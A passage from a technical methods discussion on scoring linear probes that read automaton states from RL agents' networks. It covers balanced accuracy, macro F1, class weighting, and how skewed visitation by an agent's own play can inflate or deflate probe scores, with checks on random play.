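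With $K$ states, the chance level for balanced accuracy is $1/K$, however skewed the state distribution is. A constant guess has a recall of 1 on one state and 0 on all others, which averages to $1/K$. A classifier that randomly guesses state $q$ with probability $g_q$ has an expected recall of $g_q$ on that state. These probabilities sum to 1, so the average is again $1/K$. If all states are equally common, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

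scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in a widely used software library, has an option that rescales the score so that chance is 0 and perfect is 1:

$$\text{BA}_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\text{BA} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

This has the same form as recovery, with $1/K$ in place of maj. It makes scores easier to compare between tasks with different numbers of states.

### Two probes that swap places

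Suppose a task has three states and the held-out set has 1,000 steps: 800 in state 0, 100 in state 1 and 100 in state 2. maj is therefore 0.80. Two probes read the same features and get the following numbers of steps right:

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | Accuracy | Gap | Recovery | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 780 | 50 | 0 | 0.83 | +0.03 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Probe B | 600 | 75 | 75 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

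A scores slightly above the constant guess on gap and recovery, and B scores below it. B scores far better than A on balanced accuracy, where A is only about a quarter of the way from the chance level of 0.33 to a perfect score.

The two measures rank A and B differently because they weight the steps differently. In ordinary accuracy, every step counts for 1/1,000. In balanced accuracy, a step in state 0 counts for 1/2,400 and a step in state 1 or 2 counts for 1/300, which is eight times as much. B gets 180 fewer steps right than A in state 0 and 100 more right in the other two states. Its accuracy is therefore lower by 80/1,000, or 0.08, while its balanced accuracy is higher by 100/300 − 180/2,400, or about 0.26.

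*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image-analysis software, also describes maximising balanced accuracy as minimising the total penalty for mistakes, where the penalty for each mistake on a class is inversely proportional to how common that class is.

The better measure depends on the question. If the probe will monitor this agent in normal operation, and all mistakes are equally bad, A is the better choice, although it is hardly better than always guessing the most frequent state. If we want to know whether the features distinguish the states, B is more informative. It correctly identifies three quarters of the steps in every state, which would be impossible if the features held no information about the state. A never recognises state 2, which its accuracy of 0.83 does not show.

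Balanced accuracy is therefore a better measure of whether a network tracks the state. However, it corrects only for how often each state occurs, not for an agent reaching a state by just a few easily recognised routes.

B also scores higher on Cohen's kappa, another common measure. Kappa replaces maj in the recovery formula with the accuracy expected from a classifier that gives each answer as often as the probe does, but without using the features. If A predicts state 0 on 930 steps and state 1 on 70, this expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.75, and kappa is 0.32. If B predicts the three states on 650, 175 and 175 steps, kappa is 0.44. Recovery is stricter because it compares the probe with the best constant guess, which can be much more accurate than guessing with the probe's own frequencies.

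### Class weighting

A and B differ in how someone fitted them. B's loss uses *class weights*, which make mistakes on rare states count for more:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_{q_i}\log p(q_i \mid h_i) + \lambda\sum_q \lVert w_q\rVert^2, \qquad \omega_q = \frac{N}{K N_q},$$

where $N_q$ is the number of fitting steps in state $q$. If the fitting set has the same split as the held-out set, the weight is 0.42 for state 0 and 3.33 for each of the others. Every state then contributes the same total weight to the loss.

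If the classifier can match the true probabilities, weighting multiplies each state's probability by $\omega_q$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose an unweighted probe gives the three states probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on some step, and the weighted probe gives 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. The unweighted probe predicts state 0 and the weighted one predicts state 1, although both extract the same information from the features.

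Multiplying a probability by $\omega_q$ adds $\log \omega_q$ to the state's score, so the constants $b_q$ can account for the entire change. We may therefore learn nothing about the network from the gap between B and A. B's negative recovery is also not evidence against the network, because B was not designed to beat the constant guess on the agent's own mix of states.

The fit should match the score. An unweighted fit suits gap and recovery, and a weighted fit suits balanced accuracy. Doing both takes little extra work, since they use the same rollouts. A mismatch can be misleading. An unweighted probe like A has a low balanced accuracy even if the features separate the rare states fairly well, because it predicts a rare state only when the evidence is strong.

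This matters for Allchin's results because he reports gaps in the tables for his GRU agents and classifies the random automata by recovery, though he says he also computes balanced accuracy. If his probe is unweighted and an agent spends 80% of its steps in one state, a network that partly distinguishes the other states could have a recovery like A's 0.15 and be classified as a failure. A table of recall for each state would show how often this happened.

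### Rare and missing states

When a state is very rare, a few steps can change balanced accuracy considerably. If one of five states occurs on only three held-out steps, each of those steps moves the balanced accuracy by 1/15, or 0.067, while a step in a state with 1,000 occurrences moves it by 0.0002. The survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) describes balanced accuracy as unsuitable under extreme imbalance because it gives the rare class too much influence.

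Carrillo and colleagues keep the measure but attach a proper uncertainty to each recall. They start by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $c$ correct answers out of $n$, the plausible values follow a Beta distribution:

$$\theta_q \sim \text{Beta}(c_q+1,\; n_q-c_q+1).$$

With three correct answers out of three, the raw recall is 1.0, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.99. Probe A gets none of 100 answers correct on state 2, so the usual standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the recall is known exactly. The Beta distribution gives an interval that extends up to about 0.04.

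To get an interval for the balanced accuracy, we can draw one value from each state's distribution, average them, and repeat this many times. Carrillo and colleagues compute the result directly instead. Either way, the interval stays between 0 and 1, which the usual formula does not guarantee.

Their model treats every answer as an independent trial, so its intervals will be too narrow for steps from rollouts. Resampling whole episodes avoids this, but it cannot help with a state that occurs in only one or two episodes, because many of the resampled sets will not contain that state.

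If a state never occurs in the held-out set, its recall is 0/0 and the formula breaks down. There are several ways to deal with this:

- Average over the states that do occur, and use their number to calculate the chance level.
- Count the missing state's recall as zero.
- Play more episodes until the state occurs.

Suppose an agent visits four of five states, and the probe's recalls on those four are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Averaging over the four states gives 0.75, with a chance level of 0.25. Counting the missing state as zero gives 0.60, with a chance level of 0.20. The first method is better, because the second lowers the probe's score for a state the agent never visited. But the first method can give a higher score when the agent avoids the hard states, so anyone who uses it should report how many states were missing. The safest way to compare two agents is to average over the states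 that both visit.

If a state occurs in the held-out set but not in the fitting set, its recall is defined but zero, because the probe cannot predict a label it was not fitted on. That zero is due to the sample and is not evidence about the network. This can easily happen when the data are split by episode and only one episode reaches the state.

Some of Allchin's random automata have unreachable states, which are used in neither fitting nor scoring. His agents visit at least 93% of all states on average, so missing states are unlikely to have much effect on his totals. They could matter for individual automata, which have only three to seven states each, so a single missing state is between 14% and 33% of an automaton's states.

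### Macro F1

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probes predict box pushes and the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. On many boards, there are a large number of squares where the agent never steps or pushes a box, so the correct label for them is "never". Because this makes the labels extremely imbalanced, they report *macro F1* instead of accuracy.

F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of the probe's answers for a state that are correct. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

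$$F1_q = \frac{2c_q}{m_q + n_q},$$

where $m_q$ is the number of times the probe gives $q$ as its answer. Macro F1 is the average of these values over all labels.

Unlike balanced accuracy, macro F1 depends on where the mistakes go. Suppose A's wrong answers on state 0 all go to state 1, and B's are split evenly between states 1 and 2. When either probe misses a rare state, it answers "state 0". The results are then:

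| | F1, state 0 | F1, state 1 | F1, state 2 | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Probe B | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

B still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. It predicts state 1 on 175 steps and is correct on only 75 of them. Balanced accuracy hardly penalises the 100 false positives, because they lower only the recall for state 0, which is averaged over 800 steps.

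False alarms are a serious problem in Sokoban because Bush and colleagues draw the probe's answers as arrows on the board and interpret them as the agent's plan. If 58 of the 64 squares should have no arrow and the probe wrongly draws one on 10% of them, there will be about six spurious arrows, as many as there are real ones. Such a probe could have a balanced accuracy of over 0.9 even though the plan it shows is unusable. Its macro F1 would be much lower, so macro F1 was a sensible choice here.

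The disadvantage is that macro F1 changes with the mix of states even if the probe does not. If the three states were equally common and B made the same mistakes at the same rates, its macro F1 would rise from 0.64 to 0.76, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.75. When two agents visit the states in different proportions, that alone may explain a difference in macro F1. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing language models to judge the output of other models, prefers balanced accuracy because it treats all classes symmetrically and gives them equal weight.

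The chance level of macro F1 also depends on how the guesses are distributed. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that guessing without information can reach a macro F1 of $1/K$ only if the guesses have the same frequencies as the classes. Always answering "state 0" in the example gives 0.30, slightly less than 1/3. In Sokoban with five labels, if "never" covered 90% of squares, always answering "never" would be 90% accurate but have a macro F1 of 0.19.

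The Atari benchmark of Anand and colleagues also uses F1, averaged over the variables of each game. Both the baseline and the upper limit vary widely between games. On frames from agents that play at random, the baseline of always guessing the most common value scores 0.01 in Boxing and 0.28 in Asteroids. A network trained directly on the labels, which serves as the upper limit, scores 0.83 in Boxing and 0.52 in Asteroids.

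Their own network, which learned without labels, covers 88% of the distance from the constant guess to the upper limit in Asteroids and 70% in Boxing, although its score is lower in Asteroids (0.49, compared with 0.58 in Boxing). This comparison is fair because the random agent supplies the same frames to every network. If each agent played its own episodes, the constant guess's score and the upper limit would also change with the agent.

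### Where to draw the line

To count how often agents fail to learn the state, Allchin defines a task as having a *perception gap* if the architecture could represent the state, as measured by supervised capacity, but the trained agents' average recovery across seeds is below 0.5. This applies to 106 of the 153 random automata.

The average can hide large differences between agents. Recoveries of 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 average to 0.44, which counts as a perception gap even though two of the five agents track the state almost perfectly. The label therefore describes what the training method tends to produce on an automaton, and may be wrong about any particular agent.

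For the curated tasks, Allchin instead uses a raw gap of 0.15 and regards anything lower as at or near chance. This standard is less consistent, because the recovery it requires depends on maj. A gap of 0.15 is a recovery of 0.6 when maj is 0.75, which would pass the other test comfortably, but only 0.2 when maj is 0.25. When maj is 0.87, even a perfect probe would fall below the threshold.

There is nothing special about 0.5, so Allchin repeated the count with other cut-offs. He reports how many automata fall below each one, together with the share of permutation automata among them. The last two columns are calculated from his figures:

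| Recovery cut-off | Perception gaps, of 153 | Permutation automata, of 103 | Others, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86 | 77 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 86 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 112 | 89 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 116 | 90 | 26 |

Most automata have an average recovery far from the 0.5 cut-off. It is below 0.3 for 86 of them and at least 0.7 for 37, so only the other 30 could change category if the cut-off moved within that range. Thirteen are within 0.1 of the cut-off. With five training runs per automaton, some of those thirteen could easily change category if the training were repeated, but this would not change the overall result.

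Allchin's main claim is that permutation automata are a warning sign for perception gaps, and he concludes that no cut-off weakens it. From the lowest cut-off to the highest, the share of permutation automata with a perception gap rises from 75% to 87%. But the share among other automata also rises, from 18% to 52%, because a stricter standard makes more automata of every type fail.

Permutation automata are about four times as likely as the others to have a perception gap at a cut-off of 0.3, about twice as likely at 0.5, and about 1.7 times as likely at 0.7. Permutation structure is therefore better at predicting which agents learn almost nothing about the state than which ones learn it incompletely.

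## How skewed visitation makes a probe look successful

The data for fitting and testing an on-policy probe come from the same agent, so both sets share any peculiarities in how that agent plays. Holding out episodes can show whether the probe has memorised its fitting set, but not whether its score depends on the agent's habits.

### State skew and history skew

The *history*, $x$, is everything the network has received up to a given step. It determines the state, $q(x)$, through the automaton's rules and the features, $h = f(x)$, through the frozen network. The policy, $\pi$, affects only how often each history occurs in the data, not $q(x)$ or $f(x)$.

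We can split the distribution of the data into two factors:

$$P_\pi(x,q) = P_\pi(q)\,P_\pi(x \mid q).$$

$P_\pi(q)$ is how often state $q$ occurs, and $P_\pi(x \mid q)$ is how often history $x$ occurs among the steps in that state. A policy can distort either factor. *State skew* means some states are much more common than others. *History skew* means the agent reaches a state by only some of the routes that lead to it.

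Now take a fixed classifier $g$, which reads the features and answers with a state. Its recall on state $q$ is

$$R_q = \sum_x P_\pi(x \mid q)\,\mathbf{1}[g(f(x)) = q],$$

and the two main scores are

$$\text{acc} = \sum_q P_\pi(q)\,R_q, \qquad \text{BA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_q R_q.$$

Balanced accuracy removes state skew because it doesn't include $P_\pi(q)$, which accuracy does. But history skew affects both scores, because every recall includes $P_\pi(x \mid q)$.

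*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* proves a general version of this. Balanced accuracy equals the accuracy a classifier would have if all classes were equally common and it still made the same mistakes at the same rates within each class. The second condition may not hold for a probe, because a different policy would reach the same states through different histories, on which the probe may make different mistakes.

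The formula also assumes that the classifier stays the same. If we fit a new probe on data with a different mix of states, we get different weights, so state skew can still affect balanced accuracy.

Research on classifiers that fail on new data makes the same distinction under other names. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in how often each label occurs, and "mechanism shift" for a change in the inputs that go with each label. A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes under mechanism shift.

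Experiments on other networks confirm that equal class sizes don't solve the problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted linear probes on equal numbers of examples with and without a concept. The probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that were only correlated with the concept.

The three cases below are constructed illustrations. Their numbers follow from the stated assumptions, and no trained agent produced them.

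### Case 1: an agent that keeps to two states

Suppose a task has five states, A to E. The agent spends 45% of its steps in A, 45% in B, and the remaining 10% in C, D and E. Its features contain a single useful bit, which is 0 in A and 1 in B. In the other three states the bit is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1.

The best a probe can do on this agent's rollouts is to answer A when the bit is 0 and B when it is 1. It is then right on every step in A and B and wrong on every step in C, D and E. The table compares its scores on the agent's own play with its scores if all five states were equally common:

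| | Agent's own play | All states equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Majority baseline | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Gap | +0.45 | +0.20 |
| Recovery | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A recovery of 0.82 would pass Allchin's threshold of 0.5, although the network can't recognise three of the five states. Fitting a new probe on the evenly spread data would not help, because a bit has only two values and each value can lead to the right answer for at most one state. No classifier that reads only this bit can therefore be right on more than 40% of the steps.

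Balanced accuracy is 0.40 in both columns because the recalls don't change. Rescaling it so that chance is 0 gives (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.25, which equals the recovery on evenly spread states. The adjusted score therefore estimates what recovery would be without state skew, provided the histories within each state stay the same.

How much an agent can skew its state visits depends on the automaton. If some symbol sends every state to the same state, the agent can keep returning there by picking that symbol whenever it has control. It can therefore produce strong state skew without knowing anything about its current state.

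On a permutation automaton, each symbol only rearranges the states, so symbols chosen without regard to the history either leave the probability over states as concentrated as it was or spread it out. An agent can undo the effect of the random symbols only by choosing its own symbols based on what it has seen.

On mod_5 with control at 0.5, even the agent that is best at keeping to two states would spend only about 71% of a long episode in them, with 53% at remainder 0 and 18% at remainder 2. Features that identified only these two remainders would give an accuracy of 0.71 and a recovery of 0.38, compared with a recovery of 0.25 if the states were equally common. This distortion is much smaller than in the constructed case. To steer this well, the agent would also have to choose its symbols according to the remainder, so its network would already need to hold some of the information the probe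 is meant to detect.

The parity example below shows, however, that reacting to the right symbols can require very little information.

### Case 2: an agent that reaches each state in only a few ways

In one example, the task is parity and turns strictly alternate, with chance picking the first symbol and the agent picking the last. The agent always repeats the symbol that chance has just picked.

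Two equal symbols add either 0 or 2 to the number of 1s, so the count is even after each of the agent's moves. After a chance move, the count is odd if the symbol was 1 and even if it was 0. The state can therefore be determined from the last symbol and whether the agent or chance picked it.

The following table shows a six-step episode, with the state before each step. The "rule" column gives the answer based on the last symbol and who picked it. On the right, chance picks the same symbols at steps 1, 3 and 5, but random draws replace the agent's choices.

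| Step | Who picks | Own play: symbol | State before | Rule | Random play: symbol | State before | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chance | 1 | even | even | 1 | even | even |
| 2 | agent | 1 | odd | odd | 0 | odd | odd |
| 3 | chance | 0 | even | even | 0 | odd | even |
| 4 | agent | 0 | even | even | 1 | odd | even |
| 5 | chance | 1 | even | even | 1 | even | even |
| 6 | agent | 1 | odd | odd | 0 | odd | odd |

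The rule is always right on the agent's own play. On random play, it is right at the first two steps, where it cannot be wrong, and at two of the other four.

A linear probe can apply this rule. Let $s$ be 1 if the last symbol was 1 and 0 otherwise, and let $e$ be 1 if chance picked that symbol and 0 otherwise. Before the first step, both are 0. The probe answers "odd" when

$$s + e > 1.5,$$

which happens only when both are 1. The agent's habit has turned parity, which no linear classifier can compute from the symbols, into an AND of two features.

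The count is even before every chance step and before half of the agent's steps, so the majority baseline is 0.75. The probe's accuracy, recovery and balanced accuracy are all 1.0, and its gap is +0.25. These are the highest possible scores, although nothing in the network keeps a running count.

On random play, the same features give an accuracy of 0.50 after the first two steps. Fitting a new probe would not raise it, because once there have been at least two random symbols, the earlier ones are equally likely to have an even or an odd sum, so the last symbol carries no information about whether the total is even. Balanced accuracy also falls from 1.0 to 0.50. By the formula above, with the classifier held fixed, only history skew can cause this fall.

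The skew is extreme but hard to notice, because both states occur often and the agent visits each of them in every long episode. The agent can produce only 256 of the 65,536 possible strings of 16 symbols, because its own eight symbols copy the other eight. When the agent plays, histories that lead to an odd count always end in a 1 picked by chance. On random play, half of the histories that lead to an odd count end in 0.

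The problem does not show up in the reward either. The agent picks the last symbol and always leaves the count even, so it succeeds every time and gets an oracle-normalised reward of 1.0, the maximum.

Unlike this agent, a second agent has a network that keeps a running count and picks whichever symbol makes the count even. The two agents choose the same symbols in every situation that arises, so their rollouts have the same histories and states. A probe scores 1.0 on both. More episodes, class weights or a more flexible classifier would not separate them, because both scores are already at the maximum.

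### What random turns change

Allchin's agents don't strictly alternate with random symbols. At control 0.5, several symbols in a row may be random, and repeating the last one then cancels only that one. An earlier 1 stays in the count, and an agent that remembers only the last symbol never corrects it.

Only about 4% of 16-symbol episodes contain no two consecutive chance symbols. In the others, the repeating agent usually loses the count well before the end. It would succeed on long episodes about as often as an agent playing at random, so it would look as if it had learned nothing.

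A longer memory postpones the problem. An agent that remembers the last four symbols can cancel up to four chance symbols in a row, but fails after five. To handle runs of any length, it could keep the running count as a single bit that flips whenever a 1 appears. With random turns, a policy that always cancels the chance symbols therefore has to hold the latent state, and the shortcut becomes more like real tracking as runs get longer.

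In a different context, Allchin argues that an agent learns little from reward about its early moves on parity, because a single later random symbol makes an even and an odd final count equally likely. This holds only if the agent's later moves ignore the symbols it sees. If the agent records a random symbol and replays it later, the two copies cancel, and the earlier move matters again. He notes that this trick needs only local memory of recent symbols, not the state representation that the probe is meant to detect.

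His remark is about how training might get past an obstacle, and he does not report finding a trained agent that does this. But it suggests that partial versions of the trick could occur in his setting. If an agent cancels short runs correctly, recent symbols would be more informative about the state than they are in random play, and a probe fitted on the agent's rollouts would score better as a result.

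### Why the relation between features and state can change

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the probability of each label, given the input, unchanged. A change of policy is a covariate shift if the input is the full history, because the history determines the state under any policy.

A probe's input, however, is the features, which may carry less information than the full history. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines whether covariate shift still holds after such a loss of information. It does not hold for the repeating agent. When the features indicate that chance has just picked a 1, the count is odd with probability 1 on the agent's own play and 0.5 on random play.

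This can't happen if a network's features determine the state for every possible history, because the probability of each state given the features is then 0 or 1 under any policy. Precisely stated, the claim that a network tracks the state means that the relation between its features and the state holds across policies, so no score from a single policy can establish it.

### Case 3: states the agent never visits

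Suppose the task again has five states, but the agent visits only three. The probe labels every step correctly, so accuracy and recovery are both 1.0. Balanced accuracy, averaged over the three visited states, is also 1.0.

The agent's rollouts don't show whether the features distinguish the other two states. If the network confuses both with visited ones, the same probe would have an accuracy of 0.60 if all five states were equally common, which is a recovery of 0.50. If the network distinguishes all five states, a probe fitted on all of them could reach an accuracy of 1.0.

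Averaging over the visited states is only one way to handle a missing state. Sebastiani, whose research includes measures for evaluating classifiers, raised the problem in a public discussion of scikit-learn's definition and noted that some people might instead count the missing recall as 1. That is a poor choice for a probe because it raises the probe's score when the agent avoids a state.

No such convention can supply the missing evidence, so a report of a probe score should include *coverage*, the share of the task's states that occur at least once in the probe data. Here, coverage is 3/5, or 0.60. The total should exclude states that no sequence of symbols can reach, because no policy could visit them.

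High coverage is easy to over-interpret because a state counts after a single visit. In a set of 2,016 held-out steps, a state with one step contributes as much as a state with 1,000. Listing the number of steps and separate episodes for each state is more informative. Coverage also measures only which states occur, not how the agent reached them, and the repeating agent has a coverage of 1.0.

Allchin's random automata have high coverage on average, so he concludes that the skew in his data comes from uneven visit frequencies rather than missing states.

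If the state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed, the possible states can't be checked one by one. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) study world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. To address this problem, they evaluate each model on 1,000 episodes of random actions, generated to spread widely over the possible states.

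One of the test environments is CartPole, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Errors in the predicted velocities were larger when the cart or pole moved fast. A skilled agent keeps the pole nearly still for most of an episode, so its rollouts would probably contain mainly slow states, where the errors are small. Averaging the error over those rollouts would make the model look more accurate than it is, even if the agent briefly passed through fast states while swinging the pole up.

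### Skew can also hide a state that the network tracks

Skewed visitation can make a probe's score too high, but it can also make the score too low, because the probe has to learn each state from examples and rarely visited states provide few of them.

In the five-state task from Case 1, A and B each account for 45% of steps. If the features distinguished all five states perfectly, each rare state would still have only about 157 of the roughly 4,700 steps in Allchin's smallest fitting set, and the probe has to fit 128 weights and a constant for each state. Many of those 157 steps may also be nearly identical because they come from the same few visits.

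Suppose the probe has too few examples to learn C, D and E, and gets only half the held-out steps in those states right. Its accuracy is then 0.95 and its recovery 0.91, but its balanced accuracy is 0.70. Someone who relied on balanced accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network confuses the rare states. An unweighted fit makes the probe even less accurate on them.

The remedy is to collect more data. If each rare state fills 3.3% of steps, collecting 1,000 fitting steps for each one takes about 30,000 steps in total, or roughly 800 episodes at Allchin's average length. That is about six times as many episodes as in his smallest fitting set, but far fewer than the 384,000 used to train one agent. If recall on the rare states rises as the fitting set grows, the shortage of examples was at least part of the problem.

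History skew can also make a probe miss a tracked state. Suppose a network keeps a running count on the alternating parity task but also stores the shortcut rule's answer. The agent always makes the count even, so the two features agree at every step of its own play, and the data don't determine which one the probe uses.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study probes that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They prove that such a probe will put weight on a feature that is merely correlated with the concept if that feature helps to separate the most difficult examples, even when the features that truly reflect the concept allow 100% accuracy. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that the two kinds of features occupy separate parts of the network's representation.

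In the parity example, a penalty on squared weights would split the weight equally between the count and the shortcut if both features have the same spread. On random play, without refitting, this probe is right when the two features agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, their contributions cancel and only the constant term determines the prediction. Since "even" was the more common state in the fitting data, the probe predicts "even", which is right on another eighth of all steps. Its accuracy is therefore about 0.63, although the network counts perfectly.

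A new probe fitted on random play would recover the count and score 1.0. So when an on-policy probe fails on other data, the features may still encode the state, and the failure may come from the weights the probe learned from skewed rollouts.

### Is the repeating agent's score a false reading?

The perfect score in Case 2 is correct in one sense. By recovering the state, Allchin means only that a linear classifier can read it from the policy features, and one can do so on the repeating agent's rollouts. Someone monitoring this agent in the same game with the same turn order can use the probe to get the true state at every step.

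But researchers usually probe an agent to learn something about its network that holds in other situations. Formal definitions of a good world model reflect this. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful only if different states always have different representations and its predictions match the environment's behaviour for every state and action, including those an agent rarely encounters. The repeating agent fails this standard because its features are the same for many histories that lead to different states.

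In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) set a similar standard for networks that generate sequences. After every sequence that leads to a given state, the network must allow exactly the continuations that the true automaton allows from that state. They also measured how learning from a narrow set of routes affects networks.

Transformers, the type of network used in language models, were trained on directions for journeys through Manhattan. The underlying automaton has 4,580 intersections. Some networks learned from shortest paths between two points, some from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances ("noisy" shortest paths), and some from random walks. A linear probe then read the current intersection from the last layer.

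The researchers added two tests that don't use a probe. The compression test takes two routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are possible from one but not from the other. They also forced detours by occasionally replacing a network's chosen direction with another valid one.

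| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid journeys, no detours | Valid journeys, detour at 1% of steps | Valid journeys, detour at 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

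According to the probe, all three networks represent their current location, but their performance with detours differs much more than their probe results. With a detour at one step in ten, the network trained on shortest paths almost never completed a valid journey, while the one trained on random walks always did.

The network trained on random walks was also larger than the one trained on shortest paths and was trained on about 31 times as many sequences, so the two differ in more than the kind of route. Size alone does not explain the result, because the network trained on noisy shortest paths was as large as the random-walk network, with a third as many training sequences, and did about as badly as the small one. These networks learned by predicting given routes, not by earning reward, so the result is similar to Case 2 but not an instance of it.

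The low compression scores are the closest match. The repeating agent's features can differ between two histories that lead to the same state, and can be the same for two histories that lead to different states. A probe fitted on the agent's own play can't reveal this, because the agent never produces the histories that would show it.

A small change to the parity game has the same effect as a detour. Suppose chance once picks two symbols in a row, then the turns alternate as before, with the agent still picking last. The counting agent still succeeds every time. The repeating agent cancels only the second of the two symbols, so its success rate drops from 1.0 to 0.5, and the probe's accuracy falls too. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the related, more general point that a probe can be accurate while structure it ignores governs behaviour on unfamiliar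 data.

The score in Case 2 is therefore accurate for the combination of network, policy and turn order, but not for the network alone. It supports the claim that the state is linearly readable on the agent's own play. Showing that the network tracks the state requires data from histories that the agent would not have produced by itself.

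## Repeating the probe on random play

The simplest source of such histories is chance. Allchin checked his on-policy probes this way, using the networks he had trained on the 153 random automata. The check has five steps:

1. Keep the trained network frozen.
2. Draw fresh episodes in which every symbol is uniformly random, with the same lengths as the on-policy episodes.
3. Feed them to the network, and store the features and the true state at every step.
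4. Fit a new probe on some of these episodes and score it on the rest.
5. Compare its recovery and balanced accuracy with those of the on-policy probe.

The network still computes an action at each step, but the environment ignores it. In the automaton tasks, the network also receives a flag that marks the steps it controls. It makes sense to keep drawing this flag at the training rate, because a run of 64 steps without control would itself be unusual compared with training.

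Repeating the probe on random play also helps in comparing agents. The majority baseline on random play depends only on the automaton and the episode lengths, and a researcher can feed the same episodes to every network. A difference between two agents' gaps then comes from their networks and not from how they play. Supervised capacity is also measured on random play, so the two scores are directly comparable.

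However, random play can still visit states unevenly. In no_three_zeros, another of the curated tasks, the agent fails permanently once three 0s come in a row. After 32 random symbols, about 92% of episodes are in the failed state. An agent that picks 1s avoids that state for much longer, so its own play may be less skewed than random play. In permutation automata, by contrast, random symbols usually spread the probability evenly over the reachable states.

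### Fitting on one source and testing on the other

A researcher who has both sets of episodes can fit a probe on either set and test it on either set, which gives four scores. The parity game with strictly alternating turns shows how to interpret them. Suppose we have three networks whose agents all play identically, always repeating the symbol that chance has just picked. One network holds only the shortcut (the last symbol and who picked it), one holds only a running count, and one holds both the count and the shortcut's answer. The table gives the balanced accuracies that follow from these assumptions, leaving out the first two steps of each episode:

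| Fitted on | Tested on | Shortcut only | Count only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own play | own play | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| own play | random play | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| random play | random play | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| random play | own play | 0.5 on average | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Fitting and testing the probe on the agent's own play can't distinguish the three networks. The most useful addition is to repeat both steps on random play, which shows whether the features encode the hidden state when the agent's habits no longer help predict it.

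Testing the on-policy probe on random play without refitting shows only whether its weights work there. A low score is ambiguous, because both the network without the count and the network with both features produce one. Anyone who plans to use the probe as a monitor still needs this score, because the monitor's weights will stay fixed when the agent's behaviour changes.

The last combination tests whether a probe fitted on random play also works on the agent's own play. If the probe does well on random play but fails on the agent's own, the network may encode the state differently on the histories its policy favours, and those histories could be too rare in random play to influence the fit.

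Allchin reports two of the four combinations of fitting and test data. He fits and tests his main probe on the agent's own play. He describes the other as an off-policy probe on uniform random play, which implies that he also fitted it on random play. He gives no score for a probe fitted on one kind of play and tested on the other, so his results show how readable the state is under each kind, but not whether the on-policy weights also work on random play.

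Many studies use only the agent's own play. Bush and colleagues fit and test a separate Sokoban probe for each training checkpoint, using episodes played by that checkpoint. The score can therefore change between checkpoints because the network has changed or because the agent plays differently. They could not simply switch to random moves, because their labels describe what the agent will do later, and no feature can predict future random moves. The random-play check needs a label that depends on the environment and the history so far, such as the state of an automaton.

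### The result for 153 automata

Allchin counted perception gaps (average recovery below 0.5) with both the linear probe and the one-hidden-layer network (MLP) on both kinds of play. His warning sign is permutation structure. Its *precision* is the share of permutation automata that have a gap, and its *recall* is the share of all gaps that occur in permutation automata. The counts for the other automata can be calculated from his figures.

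| Probe and data | Gaps | From the original 106 | New | Permutation, of 103 | Others, of 50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, own play | 106 | 106 | 0 | 86 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| MLP, own play | 103 | 103 | 0 | 86 | 17 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Linear, random play | 112 | 102 | 10 | 93 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| MLP, random play | 109 | 100 | 9 | 93 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

When the linear probe is repeated on random play, 102 of the original 106 gaps remain, 4 disappear and 10 new ones appear. Allchin writes that narrowed visitation had inflated the on-policy probe scores for those ten. The total rises by only six, to 112, but 14 automata, about 9% of the sample, change category.

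Some but not all of these changes could be small movements across the cut-off. On own play, only six automata have an average recovery between 0.5 and 0.6. At least four of the ten that joined must therefore have started at 0.6 or higher and lost more than 0.1. Both probes read the same trained networks, so differences between training runs can't explain the loss.

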